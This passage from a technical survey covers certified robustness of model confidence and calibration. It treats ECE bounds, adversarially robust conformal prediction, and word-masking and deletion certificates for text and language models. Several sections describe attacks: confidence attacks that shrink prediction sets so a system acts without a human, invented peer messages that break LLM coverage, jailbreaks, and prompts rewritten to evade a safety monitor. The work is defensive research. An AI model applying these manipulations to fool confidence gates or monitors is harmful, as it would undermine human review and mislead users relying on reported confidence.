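Each answer must go into exactly one group, and its score must lie within both its certified range and that group's limits. In the example, the correct answers therefore cannot enter the lower group, because their scores cannot fall below 0.6.

The solver is the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard optimisation technique. It starts with every answer spread evenly over all the groups, then adjusts the assignments and scores in small steps, with growing penalties that force each answer into a single group. For 7,000 answers and 15 groups, it took less than two minutes on one graphics card.

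ADMM is not guaranteed to find the maximum on a problem like this one. The certified ranges permit any arrangement it returns, so the resulting ECE is at most the true worst case and may be lower. A certificate must be at least as large as the worst case, so Emde and colleagues call their figure the approximate certified calibration error. They compared the solver with two alternatives, the scores that are worst for the Brier score and a gradient search on a smooth approximation of ECE. The solver found higher values than both, by up to about 0.2 over the gradient search, and the three agreed closely only at large radii. This is good evidence that the solver beats the alternatives, but weaker evidence that it finds the maximum.

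A defender can compute an upper limit on ECE with little extra work. Errors that cancel within a group can only reduce ECE, so under any grouping it is at most the average distance between score and correctness. That average is largest at the same scores that maximize the Brier score. In the example the limit is $(3 \times 0.4 + 0.8)/4 = 0.50$, which is valid but loose for one or two groups.

The exact maximum can also be computed when there are few groups. If the defender fixes in advance whether each group will end up underconfident or overconfident, each answer can be treated separately and assigned the group and score that add most in the chosen directions. Repeating this for every combination of directions and keeping the largest result gives the exact worst ECE for the certified ranges. Two groups have four combinations and 15 groups have 32,768, each requiring one pass through the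 data, which an ordinary computer can manage. The computation doubles with every extra group, while for ADMM it grows only in proportion to the number of groups.

Even if the solver finds the exact maximum, the worst ECE can be too high because the ranges are loose. For example, smoothing might give a range of 0.6 to 0.9 when no real attack can push the score below 0.7. Solver error instead makes the worst ECE too low, and the reported figure doesn't show which error is larger.

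### How fast the bounds grow

The next table shows the approximate certified ECE on CIFAR-10 for three smoothed networks, each with a different noise level $\sigma$. The figures in brackets are certified accuracy, the share of all test images that the network labels correctly and whose label is guaranteed not to change. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

| Radius | $\sigma = 0.12$ | $\sigma = 0.25$ | $\sigma = 1.00$ |
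|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.1% (84.3%) | 17.9% (76.0%) | 22.7% (43.1%) |
| 0.20 | 27.9% (76.5%) | 21.4% (70.2%) | 24.2% (41.0%) |
| 0.50 | none (0%) | 42.9% (55.7%) | 35.1% (36.9%) |
| 1.00 | none (0%) | none (0%) | 46.7% (30.4%) |

Light smoothing gave the best results at a tiny radius but no certificate at a moderate one. With heavy smoothing, results worsened less as the radius grew, but the network labeled fewer than half the images correctly even at the smallest radius. The certified Brier score also worsened less with heavy smoothing. By a radius of 0.25, it had roughly doubled for lightly smoothed networks and risen by less than half for heavily smoothed ones.

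These figures leave out every image whose label the defender could not certify at the given radius. An operator who shows users all the answers has no calibration bound for the rest, which are the answers an attacker might be able to flip. The mix of images within the certified group also affects the figures. When Emde and colleagues followed only the images they could certify at every radius, the certified Brier score stayed low at small and medium radii, so borderline images account for much of the growth.

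On ImageNet, a network with $\sigma = 0.5$ had a certified ECE of 15.5% at a radius of 0.05 and 54.2% at a radius of 1. With $\sigma = 1$, the bound was 80.9% at a radius of 3. The attacks in the first table can move an image about that far, so the certificate rules out very little against them.

At small radii, networks with higher certified accuracy also tended to have better certified calibration, but at large radii the relationship reversed. Emde and colleagues suggest that certifying an answer over a large radius favors a wide margin between the top label and the runner-up, and that wide margins encourage overconfidence, though they leave the cause to future work.

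### Prediction sets instead of scores

A system can also express doubt by listing several answers. Conformal prediction produces such lists, called prediction sets, and guarantees that they contain the correct answer for at least a chosen share of questions, say 90%. This share is called the coverage.

The method needs a batch of calibration questions with known answers. For each one, the operator computes a nonconformity score, which measures how badly an answer fits the model's output. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. With 19 calibration questions and a 90% target, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, because $20 \times 0.9 = 18$. Suppose it is 0.70. For a new question, the system keeps every answer with a score of at most 0.70, which means a probability of at least 0.30. If a multiple-choice question has option probabilities of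 0.50, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.02, the set contains the top two.

The guarantee rests on a ranking argument. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to land in any of the 20 positions, so it lands in the lowest 18 with 90% probability. This holds for any model, though a bad model gets larger sets. The 90% coverage is an average over all questions and is not guaranteed for hard questions alone.

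The size of a prediction set can serve as a confidence score. A system might act on its own when the set has one answer and call a human when it has more. This makes the set a target for confidence attacks. Suppose the second option is the correct answer to the question above. An attacker who moves 0.07 of probability from the second option to the first doesn't change the top answer, but the second option falls to 0.25 and drops out of the set. The system then acts on its own, using a set that contains only a wrong answer.

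In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) calibrated image classifiers on clean images with a 90% coverage target, then attacked the test images within a Euclidean distance of 0.125 (0.25 for ImageNet). Coverage fell to 27% on CIFAR-10, 29% on CIFAR-100 and 38% on ImageNet. They used an ordinary attack that aimed to make the classifier wrong, so coverage might fall less under an attack that had to preserve the answers.

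### Raising the threshold

Their remedy, randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP), allows in advance for whatever the attacker might do. The operator averages the nonconformity score over noisy copies of the image and applies $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, to the average. Write $\tilde S(x, y)$ for the result. By the standard bound for smoothed scores, moving the image by a distance of $\epsilon$ can raise $\tilde S$ by at most $\epsilon/\sigma$. The system therefore keeps every label $y$ with

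$$\tilde S(x', y) \;\le\; \tau + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma},$$

where $x'$ is the image it receives and $\tau$ is the usual threshold, computed from clean calibration images. If the correct label would have passed the ordinary threshold on the clean image, it must pass the raised one on the attacked image. The first happens at least 90% of the time, so the second does too.

If the probabilities in the multiple-choice example are averages over noisy copies and $\epsilon/\sigma$ is 0.5, the threshold on the average score rises from 0.70 to 0.85. This follows because $\Phi^{-1}(0.70) \approx 0.52$ and $\Phi(0.52 + 0.5) \approx 0.85$. The system then keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15, so the set grows from two options to three.

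As the radius grows, the bound on ECE gets weaker, whereas this certificate still guarantees 90% coverage but the prediction sets get bigger. An operator who wants small sets can keep the ordinary threshold, and Gendler and colleagues also prove a lower limit on coverage for that case. With smoothed scores and an ordinary threshold, measured coverage under attack was between 86.8% and 88.1% on the three datasets, so smoothing alone recovered most of the lost coverage. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) gives a lower limit on coverage that holds for all radii at once.

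### The missing sampling error

The proof of RSCP uses the exact average over infinitely many noisy copies. Gendler and colleagues used 256 copies, or 64 on ImageNet, and left a bound on the sampling error to future work. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, point out that without such a bound the guarantee does not apply to the method as it is run. Romano and Weng also co-wrote the original paper.

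The obvious repair fails because the threshold depends on every calibration image, so the operator would have to bound the error of all the averages at once. If each bound holds with probability 99.9%, the probability that all the bounds hold for 10,000 calibration images is $0.999^{10000}$, or about 0.00005.

Yan and colleagues get around this by treating the 256-copy average itself as the nonconformity score. Conformal prediction allows a random score as long as the operator computes it in the same way for calibration and test images, so the calibration images need no error bound at all. Only the test image does, once for its unseen clean version and once for the version that arrives. Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin $b = \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/2m}$ for $m$ copies, where $\beta$ is the chance of error. The repaired method, RSCP+, keeps label $k$ if

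$$\hat S(x', k) - b \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat\tau + b) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\hat S$ is the sampled average, and $\hat\tau$ is the threshold for a coverage target raised by $2\beta$ to account for the two chances of error.

With too few copies, the margins make the prediction set useless. With 256 copies and $\beta = 0.001$, $b$ is 0.116. In the running example, 0.70 becomes 0.816, the allowance for the attack raises it to 0.92, and adding $b$ again gives 1.04. No nonconformity score can exceed 1, so the system keeps all four options. With 4,096 copies, $b$ falls to 0.029, the final threshold is about 0.90, and the set is back to three options.

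The same thing happened in the experiments. The table gives average set sizes for the score based on one minus the probability, with a 90% target and the radii that Gendler and colleagues used. The third column is for attacked images.

| Dataset | Possible labels | RSCP, sampling error ignored | RSCP+ | RSCP+ with extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.1 | 10 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 14.3 | 100 | 18.3 |
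| ImageNet | 1,000 | 16.6 | 1,000 | 59.1 |

On its own, RSCP+ returned every possible label on all three datasets, so it needs the extra steps to be usable. Raising the threshold lets in many labels when many scores lie just above the old one. Yan and colleagues therefore rank each score against 500 held-out scores, then apply a steep S-shaped curve that spreads out the scores near the threshold. The curve keeps the scores in the same order, so it does not enlarge the prediction sets on clean images. On CIFAR-100 they also retrained the last layer of the network, and on ImageNet they replaced Hoeffding's margin with the empirical Bernstein margin.

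The ImageNet average of 59.1 labels has a standard deviation of 136 because the method still sometimes returned all 1,000 labels. Doubling the number of sampled copies to 512 cut the average set to 19.7 labels, and using 1,024 copies cut it to 10.3. On CIFAR-10, with the noise level always at twice the radius, the average set grew with the radius, from 2.2 labels at 0.125 to 3.3 at 0.25 and 5.6 at 0.5, which is more than half of the dataset's 10 labels.

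Later work mostly tries to reduce the computation required. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* applies the tighter distribution-based bounds on smoothed scores to conformal prediction. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) reduces certification to one bound on a yes-or-no quantity. *One Sample Is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses a single noisy copy per image, and its coverage guarantee holds on average over the noise. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) replaces smoothing with software that directly computes limits on a network's output, which also works for other distance measures.

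Another option, which takes less computation, is to calibrate on attacked images. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that coverage changes steadily with the strength of the attack used in calibration, and that one well-chosen strength keeps coverage near the target over a range of test attacks. An operator can therefore adjust coverage by changing the strength of the calibration attack. This protection does not extend to an attacker who uses a different and better method.

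### Coverage on language models

All the certified results above come from image classifiers. Conformal prediction carries over easily to multiple-choice questions, where the options are the labels and the model gives each one a probability. Free text is harder because there is no list of possible answers. The usual procedure, as *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) describes it, is to sample several responses, group them by meaning and choose the prediction set from the groups. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) points out that if none of the samples is correct, no threshold can put the correct answer in the set, so the usual guarantee fails even without an attacker. The paper's method restores the guarantee only for users who accept an error rate above a certain minimum.

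Hu and Su (2026) test an attack most directly in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*. They calibrated four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions, with a target of 90% coverage. They then showed each model the same questions with a made-up conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer, and coverage fell to 73.9%. When the made-up peers disagreed with each other, or all gave the correct answer, coverage rose slightly above 90%.

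The average hides a worse failure on some questions. When Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor, coverage on the 10% of questions that had only just been covered fell from 87.3% to 47.4%. An attacker can find such questions without knowing the right answers. Targeting the 10% on which the system reported the least confidence cut their coverage from 92.2% to 51.9%, while overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. An operator who watched only the overall figure might attribute the four-point drop to chance.

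They also tested the rule of acting when the prediction set contains one answer and otherwise sending the question to a human. Among questions where the false peers turned the combined predictor's top answer from right to wrong, the system acted on the wrong answer 12.1% of the time. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model they tested and the most confident before the attack, the rate was 71.4%.

Standard repairs for conformal prediction did little. One repair gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble those in live use, but here the questions are identical and only the surrounding conversation differs, so every weight is one and the weighting has no effect. Setting a separate threshold for each model left coverage for three of the four models well below the target, at 61%, 72% and 74%. Calibrating on questions that already included the false peers restored coverage to 90.0% by enlarging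 the average set from 2.4 of the four options to 3.1. The system then acted on its own for 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% before the attack, which largely defeats its purpose. This method also requires the operator to know in advance what kind of pressure the attacker will apply.

The false peers changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer about 75% of the time, so this is not a pure confidence attack, and part of the loss in coverage is an ordinary loss of accuracy. RSCP's raised threshold could not have helped either, because it depends on a limit on how much the attacker can change the input. Six invented messages from other models are not a small change to the prompt by any obvious measure of distance.

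Other tests on language models involve weaker opponents or none. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) applies prediction sets to a monitor that sorts prompts by safety risk. On prompts that people had rewritten to evade safeguards, the underlying classifier's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. Coverage stayed above the method's theoretical limit, but the sets grew larger. The rewritten prompts came from an existing dataset, so nobody had designed them to beat this monitor. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026), which builds intervals around the grades that language models give as judges, describes RSCP's sets as often overly conservative and large.

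Coverage can also fail because the operator changed the model. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) studies models that run in a different configuration from the one calibrated. In one test, coverage for Qwen2.5-1.5B was within a percentage point of the 70% target when the two configurations matched and about ten points below it in the worst mismatch. A calibration method meant to withstand such mismatches overshot the target by 22 points, and its average prediction set was about 40% larger.

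## Carrying the bounds over to text and language models

Adding a little Gaussian noise to an image gives another image, but a word such as "good" has no numerical value to add noise to. Words also have no built-in numerical distance between them, which *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) lists as the first obstacle to certifying text.

Language models convert each token into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers or more, and a defender can add Gaussian noise there. But the certified radius is then a distance between embeddings, which is hard to convert into a number of words. Zhang and colleagues tested this defense against inserted words on BERT, a language model much smaller than current chatbots. A radius of 2 covered about 53% of insertions drawn from the five nearest words, but only about 11% of those drawn from the fifty nearest. Strong noise also distorted the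 embeddings enough to reduce accuracy on film reviews to 50%, no better than guessing. Accuracy recovered to 84% when they started from a model already trained with weaker noise. Customers who use a model through a provider's interface usually cannot change the embeddings.

Most text methods therefore randomise the words themselves, by hiding, deleting or swapping some of them, and most of their certificates count edited words.

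### Hiding words

RanMASK, the method of Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, makes many copies of a text and replaces a random share of the words in each with a placeholder. A classifier labels every copy, and RanMASK returns the most common label.

Suppose the text has $n$ words, each copy keeps $k$ of them, and an attacker replaces $d$ words. If a copy happens to hide all $d$, it looks exactly the same whether or not the attacker touched the text, so the classifier's vote cannot change. Only the other copies can change their votes, and their share is

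$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

No label's vote share can move by more than $\Delta$. This holds for any replacement, including misspellings, because the new word never appears in the copies that hide it.

Zeng and colleagues tighten the limit by multiplying $\Delta$ by a factor $\beta$, the share of votes the original label gets among copies that keep at least one changed word. This step is correct for a known set of changed words. But the attacker chooses the words, while Zeng and colleagues estimate $\beta$ from randomly chosen ones and then approximate it by the label's overall vote share.

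The approximation can produce a false certificate. Suppose each copy keeps 40% of the words, and the classifier is always right when one key word survives and right 80% of the time otherwise. The correct label gets $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.88$ of the votes. Under the approximation, its share is at least $0.88 - 0.88 \times 0.4 = 0.53$ after one word is replaced, so the label looks safe. An attacker who replaces the key word can reduce that share to 0.48.

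RanMASK's published radii are therefore estimates, though often not far off. For a 38-word news item with three words left unmasked, certifying against five replaced words requires a vote share above 0.85 with the strict limit and above 0.77 with the approximation.

The number of words a defender can hide without losing much accuracy depends on the task. On AG News, which sorts news items into four topics, the classifier still got 91.1% right with 90% of the words hidden, compared with 96.2% with 40% hidden. On SST2, which sorts sentences by whether they are positive or negative, hiding 90% cut accuracy to 49.6%. Many of the words in an article indicate its topic, but the sentiment of a sentence can depend on a single word.

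### Deleting, swapping and shuffling words

A masking certificate fails if the attacker adds a word. One extra word at the start shifts every later word by one position, so a position-by-position comparison counts nearly the whole text as changed. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) fixes this by deleting random words from copies of the text and closing the gaps. If the added word is deleted from a copy, that copy could also have come from the original text.

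Their certificate covers any mix of added, removed and replaced words. Let $q$ be the probability of deleting each word, $\mu_1$ a lower limit on the winning label's vote share and $\mu_2$ an upper limit on the runner-up's. The label then survives up to

$$r = \left\lfloor \log_q \frac{2 + \mu_2 - \mu_1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

edits. With $q = 0.9$, a vote of 0.98 to 0.02 certifies six edits, and so does a unanimous vote, because $\log_{0.9} 0.5$ is about 6.6. Certifying more requires deleting more. On a set of emails labelled spam or not, Huang and colleagues deleted 95% of the words and still classified 97.8% correctly, almost as many as the ordinary classifier's 98.0%, with a median radius of ten edits. Deleting 99% raised the radius to 25 and lowered accuracy to 84.2%.

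Other methods cover a gentler kind of edit, synonym substitution. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies a label by randomly swapping words for similar ones and averaging the classifier's votes. Zeng and colleagues object that the defender has to know the attacker's synonym list in advance, and some attacks generate synonyms on the fly. Zhang and colleagues refine the swapping so that close synonyms come up more often than distant ones. Their radius is the sum of each replacement's rank in its synonym list, which starts with the closest synonym. A radius of 200 on a 50-word sentence therefore covers replacing every word with any of its four closest synonyms.

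Zhang and colleagues also claim certificates against inserted and deleted words, using random shuffling together with other noise. Huang and colleagues found that these certificates do not cover even one edit. As *Text-CRS* represents deletion, removing the first word of a 50-word text moves the other 49 words forward one place each and moves an empty slot 49 places to the end. The total displacement is 98, but the shuffling certificate can never cover more than 50 for a text of this length. The same problem arises for every text longer than two words.

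### Certificates on language models

The methods so far certify a label from a small classifier, usually one trained on damaged text. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead certifies labels from large language models, and fills the hidden positions with synonyms so that the model receives readable text. It then groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group. Its limit is $\Delta$ times a factor between 0 and 1 for how well the refilled text preserves the meaning. However, each synonym depends on the word it replaces. If the attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", a copy that hides the word may still receive a synonym of "polite". Copies of the original and altered texts can therefore differ even when they hide every changed word, and the masking argument no longer covers them.

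*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with a method called DiffTextPure. The method hides each token with a fixed probability, or replaces it with a random token from the whole vocabulary, and then a language model rewrites the damaged text fluently. The rewriter receives only the damaged copy, so it cannot bring back a word that the attacker changed and the noise removed. The proof holds regardless of how well the rewriter works.

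Chen and colleagues also derive a worst-case bound for any kind of word noise. As with images, the bound comes from the worst possible model, which can be found by solving a fractional knapsack problem. Each noisy copy of the text has a weight, which is its probability around the original text, and a value, which is higher the rarer the copy is around the altered text. The solver adds the copies with the highest value per unit of weight first, until the weights add up to the known average score.

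The bound applies to any averaged score between 0 and 1, which would include a confidence score. Chen and colleagues apply it only to a detector that scores how harmful a request is. They mention bounding the probability that a model begins its reply with "Sure", a sign that it is complying with a harmful request, but do not pursue this because an attacker need not aim for that word.

Their certificate covers an average of 2.02 replaced tokens for a detector built on GPT-4o, but it does not guarantee that the detector's score stays close to its starting value. The noise alters only 10% of the tokens in each copy, so a replaced token survives in 90% of the copies. In the version that hides tokens, one replaced token can lower the average score by up to 0.90, and two can lower it by up to 0.99. Certifying two tokens therefore requires a starting score of at least 0.99 and an alarm threshold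 below 0.01. This low threshold works because the detector raised no false alarms on a benchmark of ordinary requests. The certificate gives no guarantee for a confidence gate set at 0.8.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents Certified Semantic Smoothing. The method hides random tokens in the user's text but always keeps the system prompt and the formatting around it, which the paper calls stratified ablation. It blocks the model's attention to the hidden tokens instead of inserting a placeholder, so the other tokens keep their positions. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on prompts with tokens hidden this way. They certify that a refusal stays a refusal, as a defense against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its safety rules.

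The reported radii do not follow from the proof. The theorem requires the vote share for refusing to exceed the share for complying by more than $1 - 2\rho$, where $\rho$ is the chance that a copy hides all the changed tokens. The last line of the proof instead requires a lead of $2(1-\rho)$. With 70% of the tokens kept and one token changed, $\rho$ is 0.3, so the required lead is 0.4 in the theorem but 1.4 in the proof, which is impossible because a lead cannot exceed 1.

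A simple case shows that the theorem's condition is wrong. Suppose each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, and the model refuses whenever one key token survives and in 10% of the other copies. It then refuses in $0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73$ of the copies, a lead of 0.46, and the theorem certifies the refusal against one edit. But replacing the key token cuts the refusals to 10% or less. Under the proof's own condition, keeping 70% of the tokens certifies no edits and keeping 10% certifies at most six, compared with reported median radii of 8 and 28. The method reduced the success rate of one strong jailbreak attack from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this is a measured result against a known attack, not a certified bound.

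The sizes in the table are medians for the first two methods and Certified Semantic Smoothing, and averages for DiffTextPure.

| Method | Edits covered | What stays fixed | Model | Certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | Replaced words | Label | RoBERTa, similar in size to BERT | 5 words on AG News, 2 on SST2 (approximate) |
| CERT-ED | Added, removed and replaced words | Label | RoBERTa | 3 on AG News, 8 on satirical news, 10 on emails |
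| Text-CRS | Synonyms and reordering | Label | BERT and an older LSTM network | Measured in synonym ranks or positions moved |
| DiffTextPure | Replaced tokens, or tokens added at the end | Harm score stays above a threshold | GPT-4o for replacements, Llama3-8B for endings | 2.02 replaced, or 6.41 added at the end |
| Certified Semantic Smoothing | Replaced tokens in the user's text | Refusal | Llama-3-8B | 8 reported with 70% kept, 0 by its own proof |

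### A bound on confidence

There appears to be no published certificate for a language model's confidence score under changes to its input text. The masking argument gives one with little extra work. The derivation below is original, and nobody has tested it on a model.

Fix an answer $a$, such as option B of a multiple-choice question. Let $z_a$ be any score between 0 and 1 that the model attaches to $a$ after reading a copy of the prompt with $k$ of its $n$ words kept. The smoothed score $\bar z_a(x)$ is the average of $z_a$ over all choices of $k$ words. Now let $x'$ be the same prompt with $d$ words replaced, and use the same choices of words for both prompts. When a copy hides all $d$ changed words, the two copies are identical and so are their scores. In the remaining share $\Delta$ of cases the scores can differ by at most 1. Therefore

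$$|\bar z_a(x') - \bar z_a(x)| \;\le\; \Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The limit covers both overconfidence and underconfidence attacks. It is also symmetric, so an operator who receives an altered prompt can use it to bound the score of the clean one. The table gives the numbers for a 100-word prompt with 10 words kept, before allowing for sampling error.

| Words replaced | Largest change in the score | Range for a score of 0.90 | Range for a score of 0.60 |
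|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.80–1.00 | 0.50–0.70 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.71–1.00 | 0.41–0.79 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.48–1.00 | 0.18–1.00 |

If a gate accepts answers that score at least 0.8, an attacker who replaces two words cannot raise a score of 0.60 enough to pass. If the attacker replaces five words, the bound no longer rules this out.

As with images, the individual scores can tighten the range. The worst an overconfidence attacker can do is raise the scores of the lowest-scoring share $\Delta$ of copies to 1. If every copy scores 0.90, raising 42% of them to 1 lifts the average only to 0.94, while lowering the same share to 0 reduces it to 0.53.

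The smoothed answer must also stay the same, or the score of $a$ would no longer describe the answer the user sees. By the vote argument, the top answer stays the same if its share of the copies exceeds the runner-up's by more than $2\Delta$, which is 0.20 for one replaced word and 0.83 for five. For answers that pass this check, the ranges can go directly into the formulas for the worst Brier score and the worst ECE over a dataset.

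### Verbalised confidence and semantic entropy

For a multiple-choice question, $z_a$ can be the probability that the model assigns to the letter of option $a$. Verbalised confidence needs one more step, because different copies may lead the model to different answers. A copy that produces "G12D, 90%" should not count as 90% confidence in G12C. The operator can count the stated figure when the copy's answer is $a$, and count 0 when the answer differs or there is no usable number. The result still lies between 0 and 1, so the bound still holds.

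The instruction that asks for a percentage must stay in every copy. Otherwise some copies would return no number, and Kim and Kang's experiments showed how much a score can change with the surrounding wording. Stratified ablation keeps the instruction intact by hiding only the user's words. The certificate then assumes that the attacker cannot edit the instruction, so it does not cover an attacker who controls the system prompt.

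Semantic entropy is not an average of scores, but it depends on shares that are. Let the model give one answer for each damaged copy, and let a fixed rule assign every answer to one of $K$ groups. Write $p_c$ for the share of answers in group $c$. Since the model's answers have the same distribution whenever the two copies are identical, an attacker can move at most a share $\Delta$ of the total from some groups to others. The classical form of the Fannes–Audenaert inequality, which limits how far entropy can change when probabilities do, then gives

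$$|H(x') - H(x)| \;\le\; \Delta \ln(K-1) - \Delta\ln\Delta - (1-\Delta)\ln(1-\Delta)$$

as long as $\Delta$ is at most $1 - 1/K$. With five groups and the same 100-word prompt, entropy can move by at most 0.46 for one replaced word, 0.75 for two and 1.26 for five. The largest possible entropy is $\ln 5 = 1.61$, so only the smallest of these says much.

An operator who knows the shares can get tighter bounds by finding the highest and lowest entropies that the replaced words could produce. In the sotorasib example, 70% of answers are G12C and 30% are G12D, with an entropy of 0.61. Suppose those are the shares over the damaged copies and the rule recognises only these two groups. One replaced word can move the G12C share anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8, so the entropy stays between 0.50 and 0.67. The general inequality gives a lower limit of only 0.29. With two replaced words the range widens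 to 0.34–0.69. With five it covers every possible value, from 0 to 0.69, so it certifies nothing.

The grouping rule has to be fixed in advance because the proof compares the same groups before and after the attack. The usual procedure, which Farquhar and colleagues use, builds the groups from the answers the model produced, so an attacker could change the groups as well as the shares. For multiple-choice questions, the options can serve as the groups. For open questions, the operator needs a list from a source that the attacker cannot influence, plus an extra group for all other answers. Unrelated wrong answers would then share the extra group, which lowers the entropy and makes the model look more confident than it is.

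Smoothing also changes what the entropy measures. The model's answers now vary partly because the model is uncertain and partly because each copy of the question is missing different words. A model that always answers the full question correctly can have a high smoothed entropy.

### When most of the question is missing

A defender who wants a tight bound must keep few words, but a model given few words often cannot answer. Cheng and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, using their fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. The table shows their accuracy figures alongside the bound for a 100-word prompt.

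| Share of words kept | Accuracy on MMLU | Largest change, 1 word replaced | Largest change, 2 words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 65.8% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 67.9% | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 68.3% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Guessing would score 25%, so the model in the row with a useful bound has lost most of its ability. Keeping half the words reduces accuracy only slightly, but then replacing a single word can lower a score of 0.90 to 0.40.

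Better models and rewriters will improve the accuracy column only up to a point. Chen and colleagues note that if the noise removes every key word from a text, no model can respond correctly except by luck. Suppose a question depends on one word, such as "not" in "which of these is not a symptom". With 10% of the words kept, 90% of the copies lack that word, and training cannot restore it. The deletion that keeps accuracy low also makes the certificate possible, because most copies lack whichever word the attacker changed.

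Not every question should have a wide certificate. Replacing "not" with "also" changes the correct answer, and a confidence score that did not reflect the change would be wrong. Chen and colleagues estimate that even a perfect method could certify only 2.12 replaced words on average on their harmful requests, because more replacements would change what the request means.

Masking therefore suits tasks where the evidence is spread over a long text, such as detecting spam emails or identifying an article's topic. A language model's smoothed confidence might be both accurate and stable on these tasks. Masking works worst on short factual questions. The question "Which mutant protein does the cancer drug sotorasib target?" has nine words, and one masked copy in nine would contain only "the".

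An operator would also have to check the calibration of the smoothed score from scratch, since a model guessing from ten words may give almost every answer a score near 0.3. If the operator rescales the average, they must use a fixed function and apply it to both ends of the certified range.

### Added words and long prompts

The bound above covers replaced words only. For added words, the operator can delete words at random, as in CERT-ED, instead of hiding them. Huang and colleagues prove upper and lower limits on a label's vote share, and the proof uses only the fact that each copy contributes between 0 and 1, so it holds for confidence scores too. If the attacker adds $w$ words and the operator deletes each word with probability $q$, the smoothed score satisfies

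$$q^w\, \bar z_a(x) \;\le\; \bar z_a(x') \;\le\; q^w\, \bar z_a(x) + 1 - q^w.$$

With probability $q^w$ a copy loses all $w$ added words and matches a copy of the original, and the remaining copies can have any score. For $q = 0.9$ and a score of 0.90, the range is 0.81–0.91 with one added word, 0.53–0.94 with five, and 0.11–0.99 with twenty. The six made-up peer messages that Hu and Su placed before their questions would add well over twenty words.

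It helps to know which words are untrusted. Suppose a prompt contains an operator's question followed by a 20-word comment from a stranger. Deleting 99% of the comment and none of the question keeps a score of 0.90 between 0.74 and 0.92, even if the stranger wrote all 20 words maliciously. The model then receives almost none of the comment, which is acceptable if the comment is incidental but makes the method useless if the model has to judge the comment.

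Long prompts help accuracy because keeping 10% of a 1,000-word document leaves 100 words, which may be enough for the model to do its task. For a fixed number of replaced words, the bound barely changes with length if the share kept stays the same. But attackers can usually change more words in a longer text. If they replace 5% of the words, a copy that keeps 10 words misses all the changes about 60% of the time, while a copy that keeps 100 words misses them less than 1% of the time. CERT-ED shows the same limit. Its median radius rose from 3 edits on news items averaging 38 words to 8 edits on satirical articles averaging 385 words, but fell from about 8% of the text to 2%.

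### Long answers and the number of calls

Free-form answers are harder to certify than labels because, as *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains, changing one token changes the distribution of every later one. That paper's certificate concerns tampered training data, a different threat, but the difficulty is the same here. Treating any change in wording as a failure would also be too strict, since many differently worded answers are equally good.

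The confidence bound carries over to text only if the answer being scored is fixed. The exact wording of a paragraph-long answer has a probability near zero, so a limit of 0.10 on how far that probability can move is not useful. The geometric mean of the token probabilities stays in a usable range, and the bound applies to it as long as the operator scores the same written answer on every copy. Alternatively, the operator could split the paragraph into separate claims and ask for a confidence score on each, so that each score has its own certified range. But an attacker who alters the prompt may cause the model to write different claims, and the bound does not cover that.

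The remaining difficulty is the number of model calls. With 1,000 copies the sampling margin is about 0.06, as it is for images. Since $\Delta$ is already at least 0.10 in the examples above, using 100,000 copies, as the image methods do, would help little. At one second per call, running 1,000 copies in sequence would take about 17 minutes per question. Multiple-choice scores are much faster because they need only one output token per copy, and deleting words also shortens the input. CERT-ED certified each text in 2.4 to 5.8 seconds using 5,000 runs of RoBERTa, around three times as fast as masking.

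For very short prompts, the operator can avoid sampling error by running every possible copy. A 20-word question has only 190 copies if two words are kept, but 184,756 if ten are kept.

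## Training against confidence attacks and rescaling the scores

Masking most of a prompt gives a guarantee but greatly reduces accuracy. A defender who doesn't need the guarantee can lose less accuracy by training the model on attacked inputs so that its confidence moves less, or by changing the reported score without changing the model. Researchers developed both approaches on image classifiers and have only begun to try related training on language models.

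### Training on attacked inputs

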